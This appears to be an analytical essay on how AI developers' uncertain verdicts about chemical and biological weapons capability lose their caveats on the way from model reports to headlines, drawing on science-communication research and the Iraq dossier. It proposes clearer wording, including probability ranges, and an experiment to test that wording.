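The calculation also shows how much further testing is worth. If there is a 20% chance that the model is over the threshold, the government's best option without more information is to require safeguards, for an expected gain of $5 million. With a perfect test, the government would block the model if it was over the threshold, gaining $65 million, and otherwise do nothing. The expected gain would then be 20% of $65 million, or $13 million, so the test is worth up to $8 million.

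The same test is useless to someone who already believes that the probability is 0% or 100%, because no result could change the decision. Adler, as well as Bommasani and colleagues, asked for more testing, which makes sense only if the question about these models is still open.

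## Where does the caveat get lost between the report and the headline?

Before a developer's verdict reaches most readers, researchers write the model report, the company announces it, employees explain it in interviews, a reporter writes a story, an editor often writes the headline, and other writers cite the story. In the cases described so far, people dropped or weakened the caveat at almost every stage. RAND left it out of the title of a press release, OpenAI staff wrote "classified" where the model report had "decided to treat", and a Fortune reporter reported a precaution as "This means the model can".

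These are individual cases, but researchers based mainly at Cardiff University have compared hundreds of health press releases with the studies behind them and the news stories that followed.

### Exaggeration in press releases

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles they were based on and 668 related news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article. For example, if a study found only that wine drinkers get cancer more often, a press release that said wine causes cancer would count as exaggerated.

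| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases with it | Share of news stories with it, if the release had it | Share of news stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

If we apply these rates to the number of stories in each group, more than 70% of the exaggerated stories of each type followed a press release that had already exaggerated. Scientists usually approve these releases, so Sumner and colleagues placed most of the responsibility on the scientists. But the comparison cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists may make the same mistake because some journal articles are easy to exaggerate.

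Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015. The association held for causal claims and for animal research, but not for advice. They suspect their definition of exaggerated advice was at fault, because it counted a press officer's sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate as exaggeration.

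Exaggeration may not win more coverage. In the 2011 sample, 57% of press releases with exaggerated causal claims made the news, compared with 50% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from 9 points lower to 22 points higher, so an advantage is quite possible. Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage.

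RAND's 2024 study fits the British pattern well, since DailyAI repeated the stronger wording of RAND's publicity. The ChatGPT Agent stories fit it less well, because OpenAI had published its caveat and the clearest errors came afterwards.

### What happens when the press release is more careful

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested changes to press releases. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 releases just before publication. For some, chosen at random, the researchers suggested matching the headline and main claims to the evidence, for instance by writing "may" when a study had found only a correlation. For others, they suggested adding a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect. Some releases received both suggestions, and a control group received only a trivial wording change. The press offices could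 refuse any suggestion.

The researchers then compared 2,257 news stories, first by what they had suggested for each release and then by what the published release contained.

| What the news contained | With and without the researchers' suggestion | With and without the careful wording in the published release |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
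| A statement about cause and effect | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1% |

Only the first comparison was randomised, and its only significant result was the small improvement in headlines. The test was weak because many press offices had already started writing more carefully, even in the control group. The second comparison shows much larger differences, but it was not randomised, so other differences between the releases may partly explain them.

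The figures for cause and effect suggest that both press offices and newsrooms lose caveats. Journalists almost never added one, and when the release included one, four out of five stories still left it out. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) had found a similar link in a larger sample, where the odds of a caveat in the news were more than nine times as high if the release had one.

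Journalists were more likely to keep cautious wording when it was part of the press release's main claim. Among stories about studies that had found only correlations, 64% kept the cautious wording when the main claim used it, about three times the rate for a separate caveat. If an AI company writes "our model has High capability" and explains two sentences later that this is a precaution, journalists are more likely to leave out the explanation than if it were part of the main claim.

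Headline writers may drop the caveat because they are usually sub-editors who work from the reporter's story and may never see the press release. In this trial, though, headlines followed careful releases almost as often as the stories did. In Fortune's coverage of ChatGPT Agent, the error in the headline also appeared in the story's second paragraph, so a careless headline writer cannot fully explain it.

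By contrast, a University of Michigan study described by ZME Science (2022) found journalists fairly careful with scientific uncertainty. ZME Science also mentions earlier research in which half of the online stories about preliminary COVID-19 papers emphasised the uncertainty. Fiscutean and Rosu found that specialist publications expressed uncertainty more often than general ones early in the pandemic, and that general publications had returned to their earlier practices by its declared end. This difference between specialist and general publications may help explain why commentators such as Teran, who write for specialist readers, described OpenAI's precaution more accurately than some general news outlets did.

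### Do caveats make a story less interesting?

Writers may leave out caveats because they expect them to bore readers. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether they do in four sets of experiments. In the first, people read short science stories with no caveat, a general call for more research, or a specific explanation of the study's limits. The general caveat lowered readers' ratings of the researchers' confidence by 14 points out of 100, and the specific one by 19. Ratings of interest changed by less than half a point.

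Adding a caveat changed readers' interest ratings by only 0.2 points. Bott and colleagues checked whether the scale could detect a difference, in case readers were using it carelessly. Stories on appealing topics scored 10 points higher than stories on dull ones.

They also put 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom and asked which press releases deserved a story. Caveats had no detectable effect on the students' choices. A few students cited the caveat or the need for more research as a reason for rejecting a release, but novelty, appeal and audience size came up far more often. Working editors might be less tolerant of caveats than students are. But in the trial by Adams and colleagues, when the researchers compared releases by what they contained, those with caveats got at least as much coverage as those without.

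In another experiment, Bott and colleagues used nonsensical caveats, including one that began "One caveat to the findings" and continued with an irrelevant fact about a brain region. Readers still rated the researchers as about 6 points less confident. People can evidently notice a caveat without understanding it. Someone who reads an AI company's caveat this way might trust the warning a little less but still not realise that the tests had left the question open.

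### The next person to cite the story

Within a week of Anthropic's September 2026 report on the misuse of its models, an Axios headline had dropped the report's caveat, although the story itself included it. Under the headline *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) wrote that the company had disrupted five "potential instances" of work that could support biological weapons. They explained that intent is difficult to determine and quoted Anthropic's statement that the cases were not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

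A week later, Katelyn Jetelina, who writes the newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, listed the same five cases in an article available on Portside as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026). She introduced them with "some people are already trying to use AI to do harm", treating the users' intentions as known. She kept a different caveat, explaining that Claude had sped up the search for knowledge but could not replace physical laboratory work.

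Bettelheim and Owens also reported a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Another writer could easily shorten this to "70% of experts say AI increases the risk", which would present a mix of current judgements and forecasts as a finding about today's models.

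### Britain's dossier on Iraqi weapons

The British government lost the caveats from a weapons assessment when it published a dossier on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear programmes in September 2002. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses secret intelligence for ministers, took responsibility for the text. Britain joined the invasion of Iraq six months later, and the troops found no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

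The Butler Review, the 2004 report of an official inquiry under Lord Butler, compared the dossier with the secret assessments behind it (Committee of Privy Counsellors, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*).

| What the JIC told ministers in 2002 | What the dossier told the public |
|---|---|
| March: intelligence on Iraq's weapons is "sporadic and patchy" | The paper includes some of the JIC's "most significant views" |
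| August: "we have little intelligence" on Iraq's plans for using chemical and biological weapons | Intelligence "has provided important insights" into Iraqi military thinking |
| September: "Intelligence remains limited" | Intelligence "cannot tell us about everything" but gives "a fuller picture" |

The JIC wrote its September assessment partly to help the armed forces plan. Butler and his colleagues thought it would have been highly irresponsible to send soldiers into battle on the assumption that Iraq had no such weapons, so a cautious assessment was right for that purpose. But the dossier's drafters repeated its judgements to the public without many of the caveats. The inquiry warned more generally that worst-case estimates "shorn of their caveats" could become the prevailing wisdom.

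A developer can also give a model a precautionary designation because it cannot rule out that the model would help someone build a weapon. Readers who see only the designation may assume the developer has confirmed that the model would help.

Secrecy made the problem worse. The dossier said the government could not publish every detail because it had to protect its sources, which may have led readers to imagine stronger evidence than existed. The Committee of Privy Counsellors found that the dossier had already gone to the "outer limits" of the intelligence. Anthropic also withholds some weapons results for security reasons, and readers could make the same assumption about them.

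Some caveats had been easy to miss even in the secret papers, because the JIC put them in the body and left them out of the key judgements at the front. The JIC responded to Butler's criticism by adding a front-page box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence, according to *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, part of the later official Iraq Inquiry.

The dossier also used "we judge" to introduce the claim that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The Iraq Inquiry recounts that specialists in defence intelligence had wanted the weaker "intelligence suggests", but their superiors did not act on the concern.

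Better caveats would have shown the public how little evidence supported the dossier's claims, but they would not have corrected the intelligence. After the war, Britain's Secret Intelligence Service withdrew the reports of one important source and came to doubt others.

Butler's inquiry found no evidence that anyone had knowingly embellished the dossier. Its explanation was that the government wanted a document to support its policy, while the Joint Intelligence Committee was trying to give a neutral assessment, and one text could not easily do both. The Iraq Inquiry agreed that combining the two was a mistake. A report on an AI model has a similar conflict, because the company assessing the danger also sells the model.

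### Are the warnings marketing?

That conflict leads some people to distrust the verdicts. David Sacks's charge that Anthropic uses safety warnings as marketing has some logic, because warning that a product may be dangerously capable also promotes it as capable. In September, Jetelina asked whether broader warnings about AI destroying humanity were a ploy to raise a company's value before it went public, or a distraction from complaints about the industry's wealth, power and use of natural resources. She did not know, but guessed that the truth was "somewhere in the middle of it all".

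A company might also hope that its warnings will lead to rules that suit it. Large developers can afford outside audits and written safety plans more easily than small ones. This argument is weaker for laws that apply only to the largest developers, as much of SB 53 does, because the companies giving the warnings would bear the costs.

OpenAI gains if customers believe its models are powerful, so Mowshowitz was too generous when he argued in July 2025 that nobody could plausibly suspect the company of salesmanship.

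The drawbacks of a designation for the developer are better evidence against the marketing explanation. Stronger safeguards annoy customers, as Anthropic found when its biology filters caught too many harmless questions. A warning also carries legal risk, since a company that deliberately exaggerates could break SB 53's rule against misleading statements. If the FRONTIER Act passes, the government could cite a developer's own warning as evidence for restricting its model.

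Companies also have reasons to prefer reassuring results, because a model below the threshold needs fewer safeguards and is easier to sell to cautious customers. Anyone who distrusts an alarming result because the company might profit from it should therefore be equally suspicious of a reassuring one, such as OpenAI's 2024 finding of "at most a mild uplift".

Several kinds of evidence could help to separate sincere caution from salesmanship:

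| Evidence | What would suggest sincere caution | What would suggest marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Staff privately think the danger is about as likely as the company says | Staff privately consider the danger remote |
| Timing | Warnings grow stronger when test results do | Warnings grow stronger before a share sale, with similar test results |
| Safeguards | The company pays for protections that few outsiders notice | The company prefers cheap, visible measures |
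| Independent testers | They reach a similar verdict from the full results | They see much less reason for concern |

A company that only wanted publicity would have little reason to support a law that could block its own products. One that wanted regulation to give it an advantage would favour rules that burdened its rivals more than itself, and would oppose equally protective rules that did not.

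Public evidence gives some support to the view that Anthropic's caution is sincere. On the same day, it ruled out the threshold for Sonnet 4 but said it could not do so for Opus 4. A marketer might also vary the verdicts this way to seem credible, though, and outsiders have not seen the internal documents that would be most informative. Motives can also be mixed, since an employee may sincerely believe a warning that helps the company.

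### Motive does not settle whether a warning is true

Dismissing a "cannot rule out" finding as hype is a third way to misread the evidence, alongside treating such a finding as confirmation and treating a null result as proof of safety. A source's motive is a poor guide to whether its claim is true. Butler's inquiry found no dishonesty behind the Iraq dossier, but the dossier was still wrong about Iraq's weapons. Likewise, a company can have a selfish reason to give a warning that turns out to be correct.

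An example with invented numbers shows how much a suspicious reader should discount a warning. Suppose that, before hearing from the company, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is over the threshold. An honest company would say "cannot rule out" about 95% of models that are over it and 30% of models that are not. After hearing this from an honest company, the reader should raise the estimate to

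(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 44%.

Suppose the company says "cannot rule out" about every model because doing so is good for business. The statement then provides no information, so the estimate should stay at 20% rather than fall to zero. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the company were more likely to issue it for harmless models than for dangerous ones, and a company seeking publicity has no reason to do that.

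A reader who distrusts the company can still examine its evidence. Jetelina left the question of motive open and asked where AI can help someone make a pathogen and which steps still require laboratory work. Ho and Berg judged the Opus 4 tests by their design and results, regardless of why Anthropic had published the verdict.

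## How could an unresolved verdict be worded so that it is read correctly?

A developer that does not know whether its model is over a capability threshold can still report which way the evidence leans, what it did not test and why it is adding safeguards. Researchers have proposed standards for reporting AI tests, and climate scientists and intelligence agencies have long used fixed vocabularies to express uncertainty. Most of these tools are meant for specialists, so they may not prevent the misreadings that appeared in news coverage and policy documents.

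### What a reporting standard would add

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests of AI models, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria, which cover things such as the number of questions in a test and the qualifications of the people who marked it. A model report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting the minimum and zero otherwise.

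Developers who report an unresolved verdict should state which scores would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks an ability. In a hypothetical example, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test strongly suggests that the model lacks the ability, while a higher score is only weak evidence that it has it. Developers should also state what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion, whether they registered this in advance, and whether their staff disagreed about the results.

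In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard, which all three had helped to write, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published these reports before STREAM existed. Some criteria are alternatives, which leaves 23 to compare. Each of 16 was partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No developer had stated concretely what would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic had published cut-offs for individual tests but had not explained how different results would have combined into a different verdict.

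Meeting every STREAM criterion would make a model report more helpful to a reporter who reads all of it, but would not prevent most of the errors in the coverage. The criteria do not cover announcements or interviews, and none requires a developer to distinguish a precautionary designation from a finding. OpenAI could have met every criterion for ChatGPT Agent while its staff still announced that they had "classified" the model as High. STREAM also covers sets of test questions rather than uplift studies such as RAND's. For uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues give only preliminary advice, which includes being clear about what a study has enough statistical power to show.

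A later proposal, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), addresses misreading more directly. It includes a question about what guidance a report gives on valid and invalid interpretations, and its cards have separate display modes for researchers and other readers. A card for Opus 4 could state next to the verdict that this finding does not show that the model can help a novice make a weapon.

### Fixed scales from climate science and intelligence

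*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets separate scales for likelihood and confidence in climate assessments. It defines likelihood as a probability, while confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. A developer might estimate a 30% chance that its model is over a threshold after a year of laboratory trials or after a single afternoon of questions. The likelihood is the same, but the second estimate deserves much less confidence. A reader told only that the developer "cannot rule out" that the model is over the threshold learns neither the likelihood nor the confidence.

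Writers for the panel may not use "about as likely as not", which means a probability of 33% to 66%, when they lack knowledge. They should instead describe the evidence and the level of agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range to a word when the writers know enough to give one.

American intelligence analysts follow a directive known as ICD 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) defines seven bands of probability and forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Its bands differ from the climate panel's:

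| Probability | Climate panel's term | ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 40% | About as likely as not | Unlikely |
| 60% | About as likely as not | Likely |
| 85% | Likely | Very likely |

A developer that wrote "unlikely" would therefore have to name the scale or, better, print the number.

People who use these scales professionally also struggle with them. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed IPCC authors, who gave wider probability ranges for a term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". Their ranges only partly matched the official ones. In a 2019 critique for intelligence agencies, the National Intelligence University (2024) concluded that putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences had not ended the confusion. Analysts also seemed to choose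 "moderate" confidence by default.

AI developers would therefore do better to copy the numbers and the separation than the vocabulary. They could also adopt two of ICD 203's lesser-known rules: put the main message first, and explain how a judgement differs from the previous one. Anthropic has given successive models the same CB-1 designation, and it could show readers what had changed by adding a sentence on whether it had become more or less sure.

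### Six changes to the wording

**A probability range** would distinguish a model with a 10% chance of being over the threshold from one with a 90% chance. Even a wide range can be useful. With the invented costs used earlier, requiring safeguards was the best choice at any probability between 10% and 60%, so a range of 15% to 45% would be enough to decide. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that experts write down their estimates separately before discussing them, so that the group doesn't settle on one view too early. They also recommend giving both sides of a probability. A developer that reports a 15% to 45% chance that its model has the ability should also report a 55% to 85% chance that it does not.

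**Stating what the tests could not show** mainly guards against reading a result as an all-clear. In its report on o3, OpenAI said that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on an easier version of a virology test, with one correct choice per question. When the test's designers later used their recommended version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may not have been able to detect the improvement.

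**Stating which result would have changed the verdict** can reveal that the test could not have produced that result. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk in the Opus 4 trial may have been impossible to reach. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on content moderation, recommends calling such a test "uninformative" instead of reporting "no finding", and deciding how to tell the two apart before collecting data.

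**Describing a model's ability, its safeguards and the chance of an attack in separate sentences** would stop readers from confusing the three. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for testing dangerous capabilities, explains that measuring only what a model knows overstates the risk, because the model may refuse to share it. The refusal rate alone understates the risk, because a model that refuses most requests may still give dangerous answers to the rest.

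SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, reported biological ability and each version's refusals separately when it assessed an OpenAI model. It found mixed changes in biological ability since earlier models, with no distinct jump. In a test about evading screening, an early test version without the outer filters rarely refused requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all, and every version with full safeguards had refused throughout. A headline that combined these findings could wrongly suggest that the released model answered such requests.

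The chance that a model has the ability can be much higher than the chance of an attack. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has the ability, a 10% chance that a capable attacker would get past its safeguards, and a 1% chance that such an attacker tries this year. The chance of all three is 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300. Someone who hears only "30%" could easily take it for the chance of an attack.

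**Reporting an interval instead of "no significant difference"** would show how large an effect a study could have missed. Active Site could report that AI might have cut novices' success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. A headline writer could still quote only the upper end and announce that AI may more than double the success rate. That would be harder if the same sentence also gave the raw result: four successes among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without.

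**Putting the limit in the first sentence** is likely to work best if the limit is part of the main claim. In the press release trial by Adams and colleagues, journalists kept cautious wording much more often when it was in the main claim than when it was a separate caveat. "Our tests have important limitations" would be a poor opening because it does not tell readers what the developer concluded. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), on testing AI products, advises reviewers to make the narrowest claim the evidence supports and allows them to call the evidence "indeterminate". For an unresolved verdict, that claim begins "We do not know whether".

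### Rewriting Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it "could not conclusively rule out ASL-3 capabilities" in Claude Opus 4. With all these changes, that statement might read as follows. The trial results are real, and the invented figures are marked.

> We do not know whether Claude Opus 4, without safeguards, could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons that cause mass casualties. We think it probably could not, but we put the chance that it could at 15% to 45% (invented). In a small trial, people using the model scored about 2.5 times as high on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet, though every plan contained critical failures. The trial did not show whether anyone could carry out such a plan. We would have ruled the ability out if the ratio had been below 1.5, and concluded that the model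 had it if the ratio had been above 3.5 (both invented). We are adding stronger safeguards because our policy requires them until we can show that the model is well below the threshold. None of our tests measured how likely anyone is to attempt an attack.

| Part of the rewrite | Misreading it should prevent |
|---|---|
| "We do not know whether" | Fortune's statement that models at this safety level "meet more dangerous capability thresholds" |
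| No double negative | The California experts' slip that Anthropic could not rule out that the safeguards "were not needed" |
| The probability range | Treating every unresolved verdict as equally worrying |
| The ratio alongside the critical failures | Reporting only the alarming half of the trial, as TIME did |
| The reason for the safeguards | Taking a precaution as proof of the ability |
| The sentence about attacks | Taking the verdict as a forecast of an attack |

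A newspaper could report the rewrite as "Up to 45% chance that AI can help make weapons of mass destruction", which is technically accurate but more frightening than "cannot rule out". The rewrite puts "probably could not" before the range to discourage this, but only an experiment could show whether that works.

### Rewriting Meta's reassurance

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a programming model whose weights anyone can download, opens with the finding that the model "does not pose additional frontier risks beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem". In the introduction, Meta more cautiously calls a meaningful increase in chemical, biological or cybersecurity risk "unlikely". Meta lists the limits of its tests only after the reassurance. It did not try retraining the model for harmful purposes, because it assumed that a malicious user would not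 be an expert in developing language models.

For chemical and biological risks, the opening could instead be:

> On automated tests of chemical and biological skills, Code World Model scored the same as or lower than three models that anyone can already download. We did not test whether someone could make it more dangerous by retraining it, or how much it would help a person who already has internet access. Its average score was 4 points below the best comparison model's, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 points below to 1 point above (invented). We would have delayed the release if the interval had reached 5 points above (invented). We think the release is unlikely to add much to the existing risk, but we have not shown that any of these models is safe.

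The last sentence matters because Meta compared its model with other models. If those models were already dangerous, one that adds no further risk could be dangerous too. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such comparisons can have a ratcheting effect. If each new model scored 3 points above the previous best and developers treated any gain under 5 points as no added risk, ten releases could raise the best score by 30 points without any developer reporting an increase in risk.

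The sentence about retraining should keep readers from being falsely reassured in a different way. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards later, but Meta cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

### Objections to clearer reporting

The most serious objection is that a developer with little evidence may produce a range that looks scientific but is mostly guesswork. Intelligence agencies have faced this problem for decades. According to the National Intelligence University, in 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the chance that a judgement was correct and letters for confidence in its sources. It ended the trial, though some later reports still gave odds or percentages. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026), an audit of AI test results, recommends that evaluators state what is missing from an unresolved claim and the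 least that would settle it, and never give a number as a substitute.

That rule is right when experts have nothing to base an estimate on. But Anthropic and OpenAI had test scores, expert opinions and earlier models to compare, and they had already judged the chance high enough to justify expensive safeguards. A wide range would reveal more of that judgement than "cannot rule out" does. If their experts' estimates ran from 5% to 90%, the companies should publish that disagreement. They could also grade their claims in words. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses terms from "very unlikely" to "somewhat likely" for claims about whether its models might act against the company's intentions.

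Clearer reports could also help attackers, for instance by showing which steps a model handles well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposes in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) to make the main findings and a study's limitations public, but share detailed interpretation only within trusted networks. Most of the two rewrites would fit the public tier. A harder problem is that the tier may depend on the result under this proposal. If developers publish less when the results are more worrying, the public evidence will look more reassuring than the full evidence. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body, which would publicly confirm what it had seen.

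Company lawyers may prefer vague wording because a published estimate of 30% could be cited in a lawsuit or, if the FRONTIER Act passes, in a government order. California's SB 53 protects reasonable good-faith statements, but it does not stop anyone from quoting an honest estimate against the company. Lawmakers who want numerical estimates could require them from every large developer, so that the most candid company is not the only one exposed.

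Readers may ignore whatever scale a developer adopts. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* describes an experiment in which people's interpretations of the climate panel's terms differed significantly from its definitions, even when they had the definitions available. This is a good reason to put numbers in the sentence itself, though earlier research found that many people misread the terms even then. It is also a reason to state the conclusion in words that need no scale, such as "we do not know".

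### Questions for reporters and legislative staff

Reporters and legislative staff can ask developers for information they leave out. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to state what a test is for and which uses it should inform. The following questions apply that advice to weapons tests.

| Question | Why it matters |
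|---|---|
| Did you find that the model has this ability, or are you unable to exclude it? | Separates a finding from an unresolved verdict |
| Were the safeguards on or off? | A result without safeguards does not describe the public product |
| How likely do you think it is that the model is over the threshold? | "Cannot rule out" can mean 10% or 90% |
| What result would have changed your conclusion, and when did you decide that? | Shows whether the test could have settled anything |
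| How large an effect could the study have missed? | Shows how much reassurance a null result can give |
| What did you compare the model with? | Doing no better than another AI model is different from giving no uplift |
| Who outside the company saw the full results, and did they agree? | Helps readers judge evidence that the company keeps secret |

Staff drafting a bill should also ask whether each duty would apply to a developer that does not know if its model is over the threshold.

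### Testing both misreadings together

A change that cures one misreading may cause the other, so an experiment has to measure both. Suppose researchers show people an unresolved verdict in one of three wordings and ask whether the company found that the model has the ability, found that it lacks it, or does not know. The results might look like this (all figures invented):

| Wording | Read as confirmation | Read as an all-clear | Read correctly |
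|---|---|---|---|
| "We cannot rule out that the model could help" | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| "We have no definitive evidence that the model could help" | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| "We do not know whether the model could help", with a range | 20% | 12% | 68% |

Researchers who measured only confirmation would choose the second wording, although it produced the fewest correct answers.

A full experiment could use three announcements. In the first, the developer puts the chance that its model is over the threshold at 5% to 15%, and in the second, at 80% to 95%. The third reports a hedged negative result from a small study. Each would appear in four versions: the usual wording, the usual wording with a range or interval, a version with the limit in the first sentence, and a full rewrite. Each participant would read one of the 12 texts, assigned at random, then say what the developer found, estimate the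 probability that the model has the ability, and choose between doing nothing, adding safeguards and blocking the release.

Comparing readers' estimates for the two unresolved verdicts would show whether a wording informs people or only frightens or calms them. If the wording is good, estimates should be much higher for the second model than for the first. If they are about the same, readers have not understood which way the evidence leans.

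The experiment would also need enough people to exclude any increase in all-clear readings that the researchers consider too large, because a null result alone would not show that a new wording was harmless. If a proportion *p* of readers make the error under both wordings and the largest tolerable increase is *d*, the number needed per group for 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level is approximately

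2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / *d*².

If *p* is 10% and *d* is 5 percentage points, each group needs about 445 people, or 5,340 for all 12 groups. Correcting for several comparisons would raise these numbers.

Most people would never see the developer's text, so a second stage should include journalists. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis that still needs testing, that people gradually stop mentioning the limits of an AI test result as they pass it on. Researchers could ask journalists to write a headline and a short story from each version, then give only those stories to new readers and ask the same questions. A wording that readers understand in the original announcement but misread in the stories would be of little use to the public.
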